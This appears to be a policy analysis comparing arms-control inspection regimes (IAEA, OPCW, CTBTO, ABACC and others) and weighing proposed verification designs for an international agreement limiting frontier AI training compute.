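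The parties to the Antarctic Treaty have an unlimited right to inspect one another's stations, but it places little burden on them because they rarely use it. They inspect rarely partly because Antarctica is expensive to reach, but a lack of suspicion probably matters more. Few governments expect to find weapons at a research station, and inspectors' reports tend to cover matters such as waste and fuel storage. No party has withdrawn from the treaty. That is encouraging for rarely used rights to inspect states without large data centres, but it is a weaker guide to how the United States and China would behave, since both would have strong reasons to use any inspection right they had.

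### Two agreements with five parties

When an agreement has only five parties, each can practically inspect all the others. The Florence agreement of June 1996, which followed the war in Bosnia, came close to this design. Its parties were Croatia, the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, and the two entities that made up Bosnia, each of which still had its own army. The agreement limited the same five types of weapon as the CFE Treaty and used much the same system of inspection quotas.

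Several of the parties had just been fighting one another, so the OSCE appointed a representative to chair their meetings and sent experts from other countries to accompany the inspectors. The parties still inspected one another, while the outsiders helped and calmed disputes. By the end of 1997, the parties had destroyed more than 6,000 heavy weapons. The OSCE gradually handed over its tasks and gave up its formal role at the end of 2014, after which the parties ran the inspections themselves. By 2014, Bosnia had merged its armies and Montenegro had separated from Serbia, which left four parties and six possible pairs.

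The agreement has so far survived the end of that help, which suggests that outside support can be temporary if the parties use the time to build their own staff and habits. But this was not a hard test, because the parties were small, NATO troops were stationed in Bosnia during the early years, and several of the governments later hoped to join the European Union or NATO. Nobody would have comparable influence over the leading AI powers.

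The border-forces agreement of April 1997 also had five parties but treated them as two sides, with China on one and its former Soviet neighbours, Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan, on the other. Each side could keep up to 130,400 troops from its ground forces, air defence and frontline aviation within 100 kilometres of the frontier. The sides exchange data and inspect each other, and a joint control group handles questions about compliance. No party has announced its withdrawal.

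The four neighbours did not need to inspect one another under the agreement, and China dealt with a single counterpart. The arrangement let Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan take part in inspecting a far larger neighbour, a right that neither could easily have negotiated alone. Because the troop limit applied to the four states together, they had to agree among themselves on how to divide it and who would join the inspections. If NATO and China signed the kind of agreement that Finke imagines, the 32 allies would face the same task with data centres, in an industry where nearly all the leading companies belong to one ally, the United States.

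## When have treaties given inspection to a common body?

In arms control agreements between two countries, the parties have nearly always done the inspecting themselves. Agreements with more parties have given almost half of the inspecting to an organisation. Two teams found this at a research event in April 2026 by analysing a database from the Alva Myrdal Centre for Nuclear Disarmament at Uppsala University in Sweden.

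### What the database counts

The teams counted compliance mechanisms, meaning arrangements within a treaty for checking whether the parties are keeping it. A treaty can contain several, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues looked at 99 from 33 treaties. Besides party-on-party inspectors, they distinguish two types. Agreement-established inspectors work for a body that the treaty created, such as the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Delegated inspectors come from an organisation that already existed. For instance, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 relies on the IAEA, which dates from 1957.

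Agreement-established and delegated inspectors together count as institutional. The percentages that Chennery and colleagues give for the same data correspond to these numbers of mechanisms:

| Who inspects | Agreements between two parties | Agreements with more parties | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parties themselves | 58 | 20 | 78 |
| An institution | 3 | 18 | 21 |
| Total | 61 | 38 | 99 |

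Institutions account for 47.4% of the mechanisms in multilateral agreements and 4.9% of those in bilateral ones. Remote monitoring, such as cameras that send pictures to a headquarters, is eight to nine times as common when institutions inspect as when parties inspect each other. Institutions also handle 9 of the 13 mechanisms for challenge inspections.

This is a small and selected set of treaties. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) reports that its database holds 128 agreements, so the mechanisms come from about a quarter of them, and agreements with no mechanism can't appear in the count. Mechanisms in the same treaty also aren't independent, since negotiators who have set up an organisation for one task tend to give it others. If a single treaty supplied five of the 18 institutional mechanisms in multilateral agreements, leaving it out would reduce the institutional share from 47% to 39%.

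Some of the coding also looks incomplete. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that all ten clauses against interfering with national technical means and all seven bans on concealment are in bilateral treaties. But the CFE Treaty, which had 30 parties, contains both kinds of clause in Article XV, and the 1996 nuclear test ban treaty also forbids interference. The teams had only two days to work on the data. The Alva Myrdal Centre's *Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements* lists a fuller study of verification since the 19th century as forthcoming.

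Even a perfect count wouldn't show that extra parties cause states to delegate inspection. The best-known bilateral treaties dealt with American and Soviet missiles, whose details neither government wanted to show a third country. Many of the larger treaties cover things that dozens of countries have, such as reactors and chemical plants. A treaty may also have many members because it has a good inspectorate. UNIDIR's *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the UN's disarmament research institute, notes that a demonstrably effective verification system can persuade more countries to join.

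The data are even less informative about compliance, because they record what negotiators wrote and not what governments did afterwards. In a later analysis of 31 agreements, the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) scored the intensity of verification on six variables, including the inspectors' independence. Users can change the weights to see how the ranking of treaties changes. Because having independent inspectors itself raises an agreement's score, the score can't show whether independence makes inspections work better.

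### Why more parties might want a common body

Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal conjectured in *The Rational Design of International Institutions* (2001) that centralisation increases with the number of actors. They use "centralisation" to mean anything from a shared forum for bargaining to a body that collects information or enforces rules. One organisation can replace many separate negotiations and keep members from duplicating one another's work. It can also tell all members which of them have cheated, as Maggi says of the WTO. The International Coffee Organization did this by combining importing countries' reports of what each exporter had shipped.

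The case for a central body is strongest when an agreement has many parties who are unsure what the others are doing, because even small doubts make cooperation in a large group much more fragile. Koremenos and colleagues cite models by Bendor and Mookherjee in which a headquarters that monitors behaviour and excludes shirkers sustains more cooperation than any decentralised arrangement could.

The conjecture applies only if everything else stays the same. Koremenos and colleagues stress that centralisation may remain low in general because states are wary of organisations, which may waste money or gradually expand their authority. An extra party could therefore make a common inspectorate more attractive, but states might still be unlikely to create one.

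Limited evidence supports a link between the number of parties and centralisation. Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal (2001), in *Rational Design*, report that two of the eight case studies testing the project's conjectures supported this link, and the other six didn't address it. They warn in a footnote that studies that don't address a conjecture could include cases in which the supposed cause was present but the expected institution never appeared.

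Koremenos (2008), in *When, What, and Why do States Choose to Delegate?*, used a larger sample than earlier work and found that almost half of international agreements delegate something. States delegate to outside bodies more often when an agreement has more parties, when those parties differ more, and when uncertainty or enforcement problems are greater. But they most often delegate the settling of disputes, and a government might accept an arbitrator much more readily than inspectors in its laboratories.

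Koremenos (2016), in *Monitoring provisions*, found that 60% of a random sample of agreements provided for monitoring, as did 89% of the disarmament agreements in the sample. Who does the monitoring seems to depend heavily on an agreement's subject, since 63% of human rights agreements assigned it to an existing intergovernmental organisation, compared with 10% of economic ones. Her main explanation for monitoring is uncertainty about how other states will behave, which can be as strong between two rivals as among twenty. Monitoring can also be weak. Raustiala (2010), in *Information and International Agreements*, points out that some institutions have intrusive systems while others depend on states' reports about themselves, which are often unreliable.

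*21st Century Trust Issues* (Moheb, 2021), an undergraduate thesis at the University of California, San Diego, examines whether agreements with more parties use more verification methods. Across 45 arms control agreements, those with more parties used slightly fewer, but the relationship reversed when Moheb separated bilateral, regional and worldwide agreements. This is student work on a small sample, and it counts a data exchange and an unrestricted inspection as one method each. Still, the reversal is a reason not to lump very different treaties together.

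### How the IAEA accounts for nuclear material

The IAEA carries out inspections itself, rather than having its members inspect one another. Each state it inspects has an agreement with the agency under safeguards, the IAEA's system for checking that nuclear material stays in civilian use.

Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, describes three kinds of information used by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA): declarations by states, data collected by inspectors, and other material added by analysts, such as news reports and information that governments volunteer about one another. The agency compares the three and reaches a conclusion about each state roughly once a year. To deceive it, a government would have to keep a false declaration consistent with evidence from several other sources.

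The declarations start at the facility. Its operator measures all the nuclear material there and lists the type, quantity, location and form, such as powder or pellets. Inspectors check the list against what they find, and the agency then calculates whether anything is missing:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 400 kilograms of plutonium, receives 900, ships 880 and ends with 417. It should have 420, so 3 kilograms are unaccounted for. That is less than the 8 kilograms the IAEA uses as its benchmark for the amount that could make a bomb. But if measurements of the 900 kilograms received could be off by 1%, the error could be as large as 9 kilograms, which is more than the benchmark. Accounting alone therefore can't rule out a diversion at a plant this size.

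This is one reason the agency also uses seals and cameras. A seal on a container shows whether anyone has opened it, and a camera records what happens in a room between visits. If both are intact, inspectors have less need to measure the contents again. Some equipment transmits data continuously, so a single inspectorate can watch many sites without keeping staff at each one.

Analysts in Vienna do much of the remaining work. Krawec describes a database that searches the web for news, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts, and adds new items twice a day. Each analyst covers a set of countries and spends five minutes to an hour a day confirming or discarding entries. Some states also volunteer more trade data than their agreements require, or report monthly or quarterly instead of yearly.

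Chips would be easier to account for than plutonium, because they are separate objects that inspectors can count exactly. But plutonium is dangerous wherever it goes, while the same chips can be used to serve customers one day and train a forbidden model the next, so a complete count would show only what a site could do.

The NPT also treats its parties unequally. It obliges countries without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material, while the five recognised nuclear powers choose which civilian facilities to offer for inspection. An AI agreement on this model would require inspections of every country except the United States and China. The IAEA is therefore a good precedent for how to run an inspectorate, but a much weaker one for persuading the leading powers to accept inspection.

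### How the OPCW samples the chemical industry

The Chemical Weapons Convention is a better precedent in this respect because it applies the same rules to all its parties. Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile in 2017 and the United States finished in 2023, with OPCW inspectors verifying the destruction in both countries.

The OPCW also inspects ordinary industry. Each party declares the plants that make or handle listed chemicals above certain quantities, and inspectors visit some of them to check that the declarations are accurate and that nobody is making weapons there. Inspectors don't need an accusation or suspicion to visit. The OPCW selects lower-risk plants at random, with some weighting. The host gets at least 120 hours' notice, and the visit normally lasts no more than 24 hours. At plants with more dangerous chemicals, inspectors can come after 48 hours' notice and stay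 for up to 96 hours.

The convention limits how many inspections of lower-risk plants a country must accept in a year:

maximum = 3 + 5% of declared plant sites, or 20 if that is lower

A country with 20 such sites can therefore receive four inspections, enough for one site in five. A country with 100 can receive eight. A country with 1,000 would reach the ceiling of 20, enough for only 2% of its sites, so the countries with the largest industries have the smallest share of sites inspected. The same rule for data centres would favour the United States and China, although inspectors could visit all their largest sites if there were fewer than 20.

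Keeping the rules up to date is harder than choosing sites. Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that the convention's procedures from 1997 still largely work because chemical weapons haven't fundamentally changed, while AI capabilities evolve in cycles of 6 to 24 months. Even in chemistry, updates are slow. After a nerve agent attack in Salisbury, England, in March 2018, the OPCW's members took until November 2019 to agree to add such agents to the convention's lists, and the change took effect in June 2020. Koremenos and colleagues expect large agreements to be less flexible because they are harder to renegotiate, but they suggest that members could let an institution adjust the terms. An AI inspectorate would probably need the power to adjust technical terms such as compute thresholds, and some governments would be reluctant to grant it.

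### How the CTBTO shares its sensors

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) monitors without visiting suspected test sites. Its network of 337 facilities around the world includes stations that record vibrations in the ground, sound in the oceans and the air, and traces of radioactivity. The stations send their data to Vienna, where staff look for signs of a nuclear explosion. All member states can get both the raw data and the analysis.

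The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty leaves governments to judge whether an event was a nuclear test. Its organisation in Vienna analyses readings from a global network of sensors and shares the readings with them. A country that distrusts the analysis can have its own experts examine the same readings. This protects it against mistakes or bias in the analysis, but not against a faulty sensor. Sharing the readings also helps small countries that could not afford such a network themselves.

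The treaty still isn't in force because several of the countries whose ratification it requires haven't ratified it. Members therefore can't yet use its on-site inspection provisions, but the network already operates. It detected all six nuclear tests that North Korea announced between 2006 and 2017, although North Korea has never signed the treaty. A verification system has no legal power to verify compliance by countries outside the treaty, as UNIDIR points out, but sensors elsewhere can still pick up what those countries do.

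Seismometers can detect an underground nuclear explosion from other countries, but measuring a training run accurately would require meters inside the data centre, and therefore the host's permission. The CTBTO is thus a better model for sharing data among many governments than for obtaining it.

### Why Argentina and Brazil have two inspectorates

Argentina and Brazil set up a joint agency, ABACC, in 1991 to check each other's nuclear material. It has a small permanent staff from both countries, but most of its inspectors work for national authorities or research centres and join ABACC for particular missions. Inspectors from each country visit sites in the other, but they work for ABACC under common procedures. The IAEA also inspects both countries and reaches its own conclusions, under an agreement that requires the two agencies to avoid unnecessary duplication.

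ABACC and the IAEA each check both Argentina and Brazil, which reassures two audiences. ABACC gives each country a direct part in checking its neighbour. The IAEA gives other governments a reason to believe the results, when they might otherwise have wondered whether the two neighbours were covering for each other. The number of inspection relations can't explain this design, because it has four one-way relations, and the countries would have had only two if they had simply inspected each other.

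The United States and China might find a joint agency easier to accept than a worldwide one, for much the same reason that Daley proposes a joint secretariat. Other countries would still want an outside body if they were restricting their own AI development in return. Argentina and Brazil were an easier case than the United States and China because neither had nuclear weapons and their presidents had been visiting each other's nuclear sites since the 1980s.

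### What a common body needs from its members

An inspectorate needs people who understand what they are inspecting. Andersson Sundén and colleagues say that about 100 international civil servants enforce the Chemical Weapons Convention, and that the OPCW's seven-year limit on employment already causes it to lose expertise. The limit alone means that at least one in seven staff must be replaced in an average year.

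To see how much turnover matters, suppose an inspectorate needs 18 months to fill a post and train the new inspector, and that it starts only when the previous one leaves. The share of posts without a trained inspector is then

time to replace ÷ (time to replace + time served)

This comes to 18% if inspectors stay for seven years and 43% if they leave for industry after two. An organisation can prepare for a seven-year limit by hiring early, but it gets little warning when an AI company recruits one of its best engineers.

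That is a serious risk, given how much more AI companies pay. A hundred inspectors on $130,000, the top of the current range, would cost $13 million a year. Paying them the $500,000 to $3 million that senior AI engineers may earn would cost $50 million to $300 million. Even the highest figure is small compared with the cost of a frontier data centre, so the main obstacle to matching those salaries would probably be political. International organisations have fixed pay scales, and members might object to an inspector earning more than the head of the agency.

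The inspectorate might not need many such people, however. Technicians could count chips, check seals and read meters, leaving a few specialists to interpret the results. Borrowing inspectors for single missions, as ABACC does, could also help, because engineers would not have to give up their careers. But most leading experts work for the companies the inspectorate would check. An engineer on loan from one company would see inside a competitor's data centre, and one who inspected their own employer would be even harder to trust.

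Inspectors also depend on the host government's consent, even after it has signed a treaty. Governments issue inspectors' visas and can reject individual inspectors. In September 2023, Iran withdrew its approval of several of the IAEA's most experienced inspectors. The agency's director general condemned the decision but acknowledged that the safeguards agreement formally allowed it. In 2004, Brazil refused to let IAEA inspectors see the centrifuges at its enrichment plant in Resende, saying it wanted to protect its technology. The two sides compromised by keeping parts of the machines hidden. North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors in December 2002 and announced its withdrawal from the NPT the following month.

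Governments influence inspection rules well before any visit takes place. Under the rule of reciprocity that UNIDIR describes in arms control, each party would like to look deeply into the others' affairs but can expect to do so only if it accepts equal scrutiny. A government that won't open its own data centres to inspectors therefore has a reason to argue for weak inspection rights everywhere.

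Members also control the money. Koremenos and colleagues expect states that contribute more to an institution to demand more say over it, and the others to agree in order to keep them involved. For example, in April 2002 the OPCW's members voted to remove its first director-general, José Bustani, after a campaign by the United States, the largest contributor to its budget. An international tribunal later ruled that his dismissal was unlawful, but he didn't return to the post. If the United States and China provided most of the funding for an AI inspectorate, its head would know that either could threaten the budget after an unwelcome finding. Fixed contributions paid several years ahead would offer some protection, if members agreed to them at the start.

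States also continue to rely on their own intelligence services. This can help a common body, since the IAEA accepts information that governments supply about one another, but a powerful state can also prefer its own conclusions. In March 2003, the IAEA told the UN Security Council that it had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. American officials wrongly maintained that it had, and the United States and its allies invaded later that month.

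## What inspection designs have been proposed for a multilateral AI agreement?

Most designs for an AI agreement combine a common body with checks by individual states, so that powerful governments could keep their own sources of evidence. The designs differ mainly on who may enter a data centre, who sees the raw evidence and who decides how to respond. They also cover very different amounts of computing, which affects how many countries would have anything to inspect.

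### A coalition led by two states

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, published a draft treaty with its articles written out. They believe that superintelligence built with current methods could cause human extinction, and they want to halt progress towards it until it can be made safe, possibly for decades.

Under the draft, members would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and would need permission for runs above 10^22. The ban would cover models well behind the frontier, such as DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024 that took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train. A stricter limit of 10^23 would apply to further training of existing models, because developers have released many of them publicly and nobody can recall them.

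Members would also have to keep any connected group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 processors at a declared site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues calculate that, running at half capacity, these chips would perform 10^22 operations in about a week but would need two years to perform 10^24. An unmonitored group of this size would therefore be little use for forbidden training.

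Sixteen chips is very few by frontier standards, and companies, universities and government agencies in dozens of countries presumably own more than that, so most parties would have at least one declared site. If the limit were set near the frontier, most parties would have no sites to declare. The inspectors' workload may therefore depend as much on how strict the limit is as on how many parties there are.

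An Executive Council would govern the agreement. At first its only members would be the United States and China, each with a veto. The council would set policy, approve challenge inspections and appoint the director-general of a technical body. That body would keep the chip registers and coordinate verification. In an emergency, the director-general could change a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

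Suppose a company in Brazil wanted to train a model with 5 × 10^22 operations. Brazil would report the run to the technical body in advance and give the body's staff supervised access to all the code and training data. Inspectors from the United States and China would then go to the data centre and check that the code used only approved techniques. The run could start only if both countries' inspectors agreed in writing. The technical body could watch the run, ask for copies of the unfinished model and order a pause. It would share information about the run with the American and Chinese governments. The draft gives Brazil no matching right to approve American or Chinese runs.

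The council acts by consensus, so the United States or China could apparently veto a challenge inspection of its own sites. Neither could count on the common body to investigate the other, which makes their independent checks on each other much more important.

### A network of monitors with inspectors behind it

Andersson Sundén and colleagues would rather create a new organisation than give the IAEA more work. They model its dealings with companies on the OPCW's and its technical design on the CTBTO's. The organisation would run a Global AI Monitoring Network that collects data on electricity grids, chip exports and cloud use, and readings that companies volunteer. Inspectors would routinely visit the most important sites. They would visit other sites if the data looked odd or a party asked them to, and some anomalies would automatically trigger a challenge inspection.

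This arrangement needs only 10 formal monitoring relations for ten parties. But Andersson Sundén and colleagues also want the treaty to protect national technical means, so the leading states could keep watching everyone else. If the United States and China both did so, the total would rise to 28, the same as under the MIRI draft. The difference is that Brazil would have to admit only the organisation's inspectors to its data centres, while the two leaders would have to rely on satellites and intelligence.

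The quality of the network would depend on who supplied the data. State Grid, a state-owned company, delivers electricity to most of China, and a government that wanted to hide a training run could order such a company to change its figures. A company that is hiding something is also unlikely to volunteer readings. Export data are harder to fake because the exporting and importing countries each have a record of the same shipment. The network would probably be better at catching companies that deceive their governments than governments that hide their own training runs.

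Andersson Sundén and colleagues recommend that the parties share information, but they don't specify whether every party would receive the raw data or who would decide whether a party had broken the treaty. Sharing raw data with every member, as the CTBTO does, would be risky in an AI agreement because records of cloud use could reveal what a company's customers were working on.

### Shared sites that members can switch off

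A more radical design, multi-sovereign deterrence, would have an international organisation gather most of the world's frontier computing at a few sites, starting with the largest existing training centres. The organisation would supervise all AI research above a compute threshold and monitor everything that passed between the AI systems and the outside world. Member states would use the resulting models for approved purposes, under quotas that took account of their populations and needs.

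The organisation would start with a strong executive, like that of the European Coal and Steel Community, which France, West Germany and four other countries set up in the early 1950s to manage their coal and steel industries together. Governments and a parliamentary body would keep it in check. If a member refused an inspection, the organisation could cut off its access to the best models, then to all advanced models, and in the worst cases to computing in general, with more votes required for harsher measures.

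States would also keep ways to stop the organisation or one another. If about 30% of members agreed, they could switch off chips remotely. As a last resort, a single state could attack a site, which is why the sites would be far from cities. The design extends an idea called mutual assured AI malfunction, in which states deter a rival's bid for dominance by threatening to sabotage its data centres.

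If the organisation checked each of ten members for hidden chips, and each member checked the organisation, there would be 20 one-way relations. If the members checked one another too, there would be 110:

one-way relations = n + n + n(n−1) = n(n+1)

Checking might be easier if only one organisation may do large-scale training, because any large training run elsewhere would then be a breach, whatever its exact size. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* calls this arrangement an international monopoly and argues that it would need less invasive monitoring, though states might lose some sovereignty. Many scholars and policymakers preferred an international monopoly in the early nuclear era. In 1946, for instance, the United States proposed an international authority to control dangerous nuclear work, with no veto over the punishment of violators. The Soviet Union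 rejected the plan and continued building its own bomb.

The off-switch would be much more useful to some members than to others. In the agreement Finke imagines between China and the 32 members of NATO, the 30% threshold would be ten states. Ten NATO members could switch off China's chips, but China could never find nine partners to switch off America's, so it would be foolish for China to join on those terms. The rules could require votes from both sides, but then each side could protect its own members, which the low threshold is meant to prevent.

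The threat of attack is also a poor basis for trust. During a crisis, a government might strike a shared site for fear that the host was about to seize it, and the host might seize the site for fear of a strike. This design would probably appeal only to governments that already feared advanced AI enough to prefer a common project to one of their own.

### Auditors and open research

The AI Futures Project, a research group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, combines declared chips and audited clusters with transparent research in its Plan A of July 2026. If laboratories were open about their research, the other parties could learn about a new training method without interviewing the people who discovered it. Deciding how open they should be is difficult because published results would also reach non-members and might help them train powerful models on fewer chips. Scher and colleagues would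 instead forbid members to publish or teach the most dangerous research.

Auditors could also start work without waiting for better monitoring technology. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, proposes that the United States and China give auditors comprehensive access to their major AI companies. There are few such companies, so the number of audits would be manageable, and auditors who could read internal messages and budgets might notice a forbidden project that would not show up in power-use data. But they would miss a secret government project outside those companies. Comprehensive access would also expose many secrets, so the choice of auditor would matter a great deal.

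Martin and Kelly (2026) likewise argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that independent auditors could check limits on frontier AI. They would apply such limits to deployment as well as development. A compute threshold alone doesn't restrict what a company does with a model after training it.

### How the designs compare

The main differences between the three most fully described designs are as follows.

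| | US–China coalition | New inspectorate | Shared sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who inspects | Technical body, with American and Chinese inspectors | The inspectorate's own staff | The organisation and its member states |
| Who receives raw data | Technical body; information on declared runs goes to the two leaders | Undecided | The organisation, under the eye of national authorities |
| Who decides | Two-member council with vetoes | Undecided | Strong executive, with votes by member states |
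| How it covers non-members | Denies them chips, then escalates from sanctions to sabotage | Chip export data and national technical means | Presses them to join, with force as a last resort |
| One-way relations for ten parties | 28 | 10 | 20 to 110 |

The number of relations in a design is a poor guide to how intrusive it would be. The new inspectorate has the fewest relations because it leaves national intelligence outside the formal structure. Under the shared-sites design, a member could have many observers but little left on its own territory for them to see.

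### What eight proposals have in common

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared the technical measures in eight proposals, including the MIRI draft. They grouped similar measures together and recorded which proposals included each kind. These are some of the totals:

| Measure | Proposals that include it |
|---|---|
| On-site inspectors | 7 of 8 |
| Register of chip locations | 7 |
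| Challenge inspections | 6 |
| Tracking of chip production | 6 |
| Satellite surveillance | 6 |
| Whistleblower protection | 5 |
| Official approval before training | 4 |
| Export controls on AI chips | 3 |
| Inspections of chip factories | 3 |
| Moving chips into monitored sites | 1 |
| Limits on non-members' access to cloud computing | 1 |

Researchers broadly agree that inspectors should visit sites and that someone should keep a list of where the chips are. They have given much less thought to keeping chips and computing away from countries that don't join. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the proposals focus mainly on preventing the misuse of monitored chips and do less to address new chips that escape monitoring or old ones that were never declared. Two of the eight proposals contain no measures for finding hidden sites. This omission is worrying because Koopmanschap and Barten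 expect this search to be the first part of verification to become impossible as dangerous training requires fewer chips.

The consensus among seven of the eight proposals is weaker than the count suggests, because Aaron Scher is an author of three of them and researchers in this small field read and cite one another. The tables also give a passing suggestion the same weight as a detailed plan. For example, they list only the MIRI draft as restricting non-members' cloud access, but its notes on chip production describe a ban on renting chips to non-members as something the coalition could add if necessary. Without such a ban, non-members could still rent chips in member countries, where inspectors would be monitoring them.

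Koopmanschap and Barten left out proposals that mainly discuss institutions and did not assess legal, commercial or sovereignty problems. Their comparison can therefore show which tools researchers favour, but not whether governments would let foreign inspectors use them.

### Small councils with wide membership

An obvious objection to the MIRI draft is that two countries would run an agreement that binds everyone. Their power would extend beyond training runs to all sales of chip-making equipment between members, which would need the council's consensus. China could therefore stop the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines, from selling one to South Korea.

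Scher and colleagues reply that the United States and China are indispensable to any agreement and that a small council can adapt more quickly. A calculation supports the point about speed. If each member independently supports 90% of proposals and any member can veto, a council of two would approve 81% of proposals, a council of five 59% and a council of ten 35%.

But the delay comes mainly from the veto. If a proposal needed only seven votes out of ten, the larger council would approve almost 99% of proposals. Scher and colleagues say they modelled their council on the nuclear inspectorate's Board of Governors, but that board has 35 members and no member has a veto. The OPCW's Executive Council has 41 members, with some seats for countries with large chemical industries, and it can also decide by vote. An AI council could similarly guarantee seats to the countries with the most chips and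 let the other parties elect the rest.

The United States and China would probably refuse to join a council that could outvote them on everything. They might accept one that let each of them veto changes to the compute thresholds but not inspections. This would protect both from tighter limits they opposed and assure smaller parties that both could still be inspected.

Voting can also produce a decision that the most important country ignores. *AI needs trust*, a commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes how a single state could block the nuclear test ban treaty in 1996 because the negotiators worked by consensus. Australia got around this by taking the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it. India, which had blocked the treaty, still hasn't signed it.

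The MIRI draft is in one respect fairer than the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, because the United States and China would accept the same ban on large training runs as Brazil. They would also pay the coalition's entire regular budget as long as they were the only council members. Smaller states might favor this arrangement if they feared an AI race more than being governed by the United States and China, the two countries most likely to win one.

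Other states would have a stronger case for sharing power if they had something the leaders needed. The Netherlands and South Korea are vital to the supply of advanced chips, and Scher and colleagues expect that states with this kind of leverage might join the council. Each new member with a veto would make decisions harder, but leaving out an essential supplier could make the agreement unworkable.

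### Equal rights and secrets

Giving every party equal access could also spread sensitive information. Under the MIRI draft, the technical body and the two leading states would have access to the details of a declared training run. If an agreement had ten parties and all of them had the same access, nine foreign governments might learn how a company trains its models.

Governments could give every party an equal vote on the findings without giving every party the raw evidence. A small state would then have to trust the technical body's summary, which might be easier if some of the state's citizens worked there. Scher and colleagues would also allow lighter physical access and more automated monitoring at sensitive sites, such as military data centres. They acknowledge that other members might consider this unfair. The arrangement would be especially hard to defend if most of these sites belonged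 to the two countries that had written the rules.

An agreement could also leave out activities that inspectors can't check without learning too much. As Daley recounts in War on the Rocks, the 1963 test ban treaty left out underground tests, the ones that required intrusive inspections. An AI agreement could ban only the very largest training runs, which are the easiest to detect from outside. The parties would give up some safety for privacy, and how much safety they lost would depend on what smaller runs could produce.

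### Countries that stay outside

The MIRI Technical Governance Team, which includes Scher and colleagues, has published a reply to the objection that developers could move to a country outside the agreement. The team accepts that this is a real danger, since researchers could emigrate, members could secretly move forbidden projects abroad, and companies in non-member countries could undercut those that had to pay for compliance.

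The team would deal with non-members mainly by denying them chips. Members would sell chips freely to one another under the technical body's supervision, but would normally refuse to sell them to anyone else. They could also ban imports of AI services from non-members. Countries that joined could use the coalition's computing for approved purposes, and poorer members would get technical help and have part of the costs covered.

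These measures would be strong at first, because only a handful of companies make the essential equipment. Old chips also fail or become obsolete, so a country that couldn't buy replacements would gradually lose capacity. But better algorithms would pull in the other direction. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of capability fall by a factor of three each year. Suppose a non-member lost a third of its chips each year and its researchers kept up that rate of progress:

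effective capacity after one year = 2/3 × 3 = 2 times the original

Its effective capacity would double each year even though its stock of chips was shrinking. The draft therefore restricts research as well as chips, and would require members to stop their citizens from helping forbidden projects abroad. The factor of three is probably far too high for an isolated country, since it reflects the work of well-funded laboratories around the world that learn from one another. Still, if research continued outside the agreement, chip controls would only delay AI development.

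Countries outside the agreement would be easier to monitor if more countries joined. Ten members would have to monitor the other 183 countries in the United Nations, or about 18 each, while 100 members would have only 93 to monitor, or fewer than one each. Most outsiders would need little attention, but the MIRI Technical Governance Team is right that the burden would be greatest early on, when few countries had joined. It expects the United States and China to bear much of that early burden.

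Taiwan could not easily sign a treaty alongside China, but Scher and colleagues point to a precedent in nuclear inspections. Although Taiwan isn't a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, it admits IAEA inspectors under an agreement with the agency and the United States. A similar agreement could let inspectors into its chip factories without settling Taiwan's political status. Beijing would still have to tolerate the agreement, and might object if the United States were again a party.

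The draft is less convincing about members that leave. A departing country would have to spend 12 months helping to neutralise its monitored chips, and would face sanctions, cyberattacks or the seizure of its hardware if it then raced for superintelligence. A country leaving in order to race would have no reason to help. If it had nuclear weapons, the remaining members might also hesitate to attack its data centres.

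### Would the designs work with Chinese institutions?

Several proposals rely on national regulators that can stop a company's training run without political approval. China has no such regulators, because its agencies answer to the Communist Party, which may want the company to succeed. Officials in a province with a large AI company may also be tempted to warn it about inspections or overlook a missing record, because the company brings the province jobs, investment and prestige.

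Something similar happened in the 2010s, when Beijing set targets for reducing air pollution and some local officials under-reported emissions or tampered with monitoring stations to protect their industries. Central government teams later began to inspect the provinces directly, which made cheating riskier. The episode suggests that central authorities can enforce a rule when they want to, and that an agreement shouldn't treat a provincial office's report as independent evidence.

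A treaty could avoid some of these difficulties by relying on facts that outsiders can check. Foreign inspectors can count the chips in a data centre whether or not the local regulator is independent. China already admits IAEA inspectors to some civilian nuclear sites and OPCW inspectors to chemical plants, without having had to create agencies outside Party control. The MIRI draft is fairly well suited to China because it would put foreign inspectors at the data centres. The monitoring network would be more vulnerable, since much of its information would come from Chinese companies and officials.

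Independent regulators in any country can catch a company that breaks the rules against its government's wishes, but they are unlikely to report a secret project run by the government itself. The United States would also face legal difficulties, because most of its data centres are private property. Scher and colleagues suggest that if the government had to move privately owned chips into monitored sites, it could use its power to take property for public purposes, with compensation. The owners would probably challenge this in court.

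### Inspectors from countries without frontier laboratories

Countries without leading AI companies may have an advantage as inspectors. The Lowy Institute makes the case for Australia, which has no frontier laboratory that it would need to protect or that could profit from a competitor's secrets. Australia also has experience with verification, since it hosts 21 of the test ban treaty's monitoring facilities, the third-highest number of any country, and has a government office that deals with nuclear and chemical verification.

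Australia also has about 160 data centres, with another 90 in development, where researchers could test monitoring equipment before an agreement depended on it. The Lowy Institute suggests that companies could volunteer their sites for these trials and that builders could install the equipment in new data centres from the start. The results would be useful to any future inspectorate.

Current funding is modest. Australia's AI Safety Institute, whose job doesn't explicitly include verification, has A$29.9 million over four years, or about A$7.5 million a year. Paying a hundred inspectors even the lowest salary for senior AI engineers would cost several times that annual budget.

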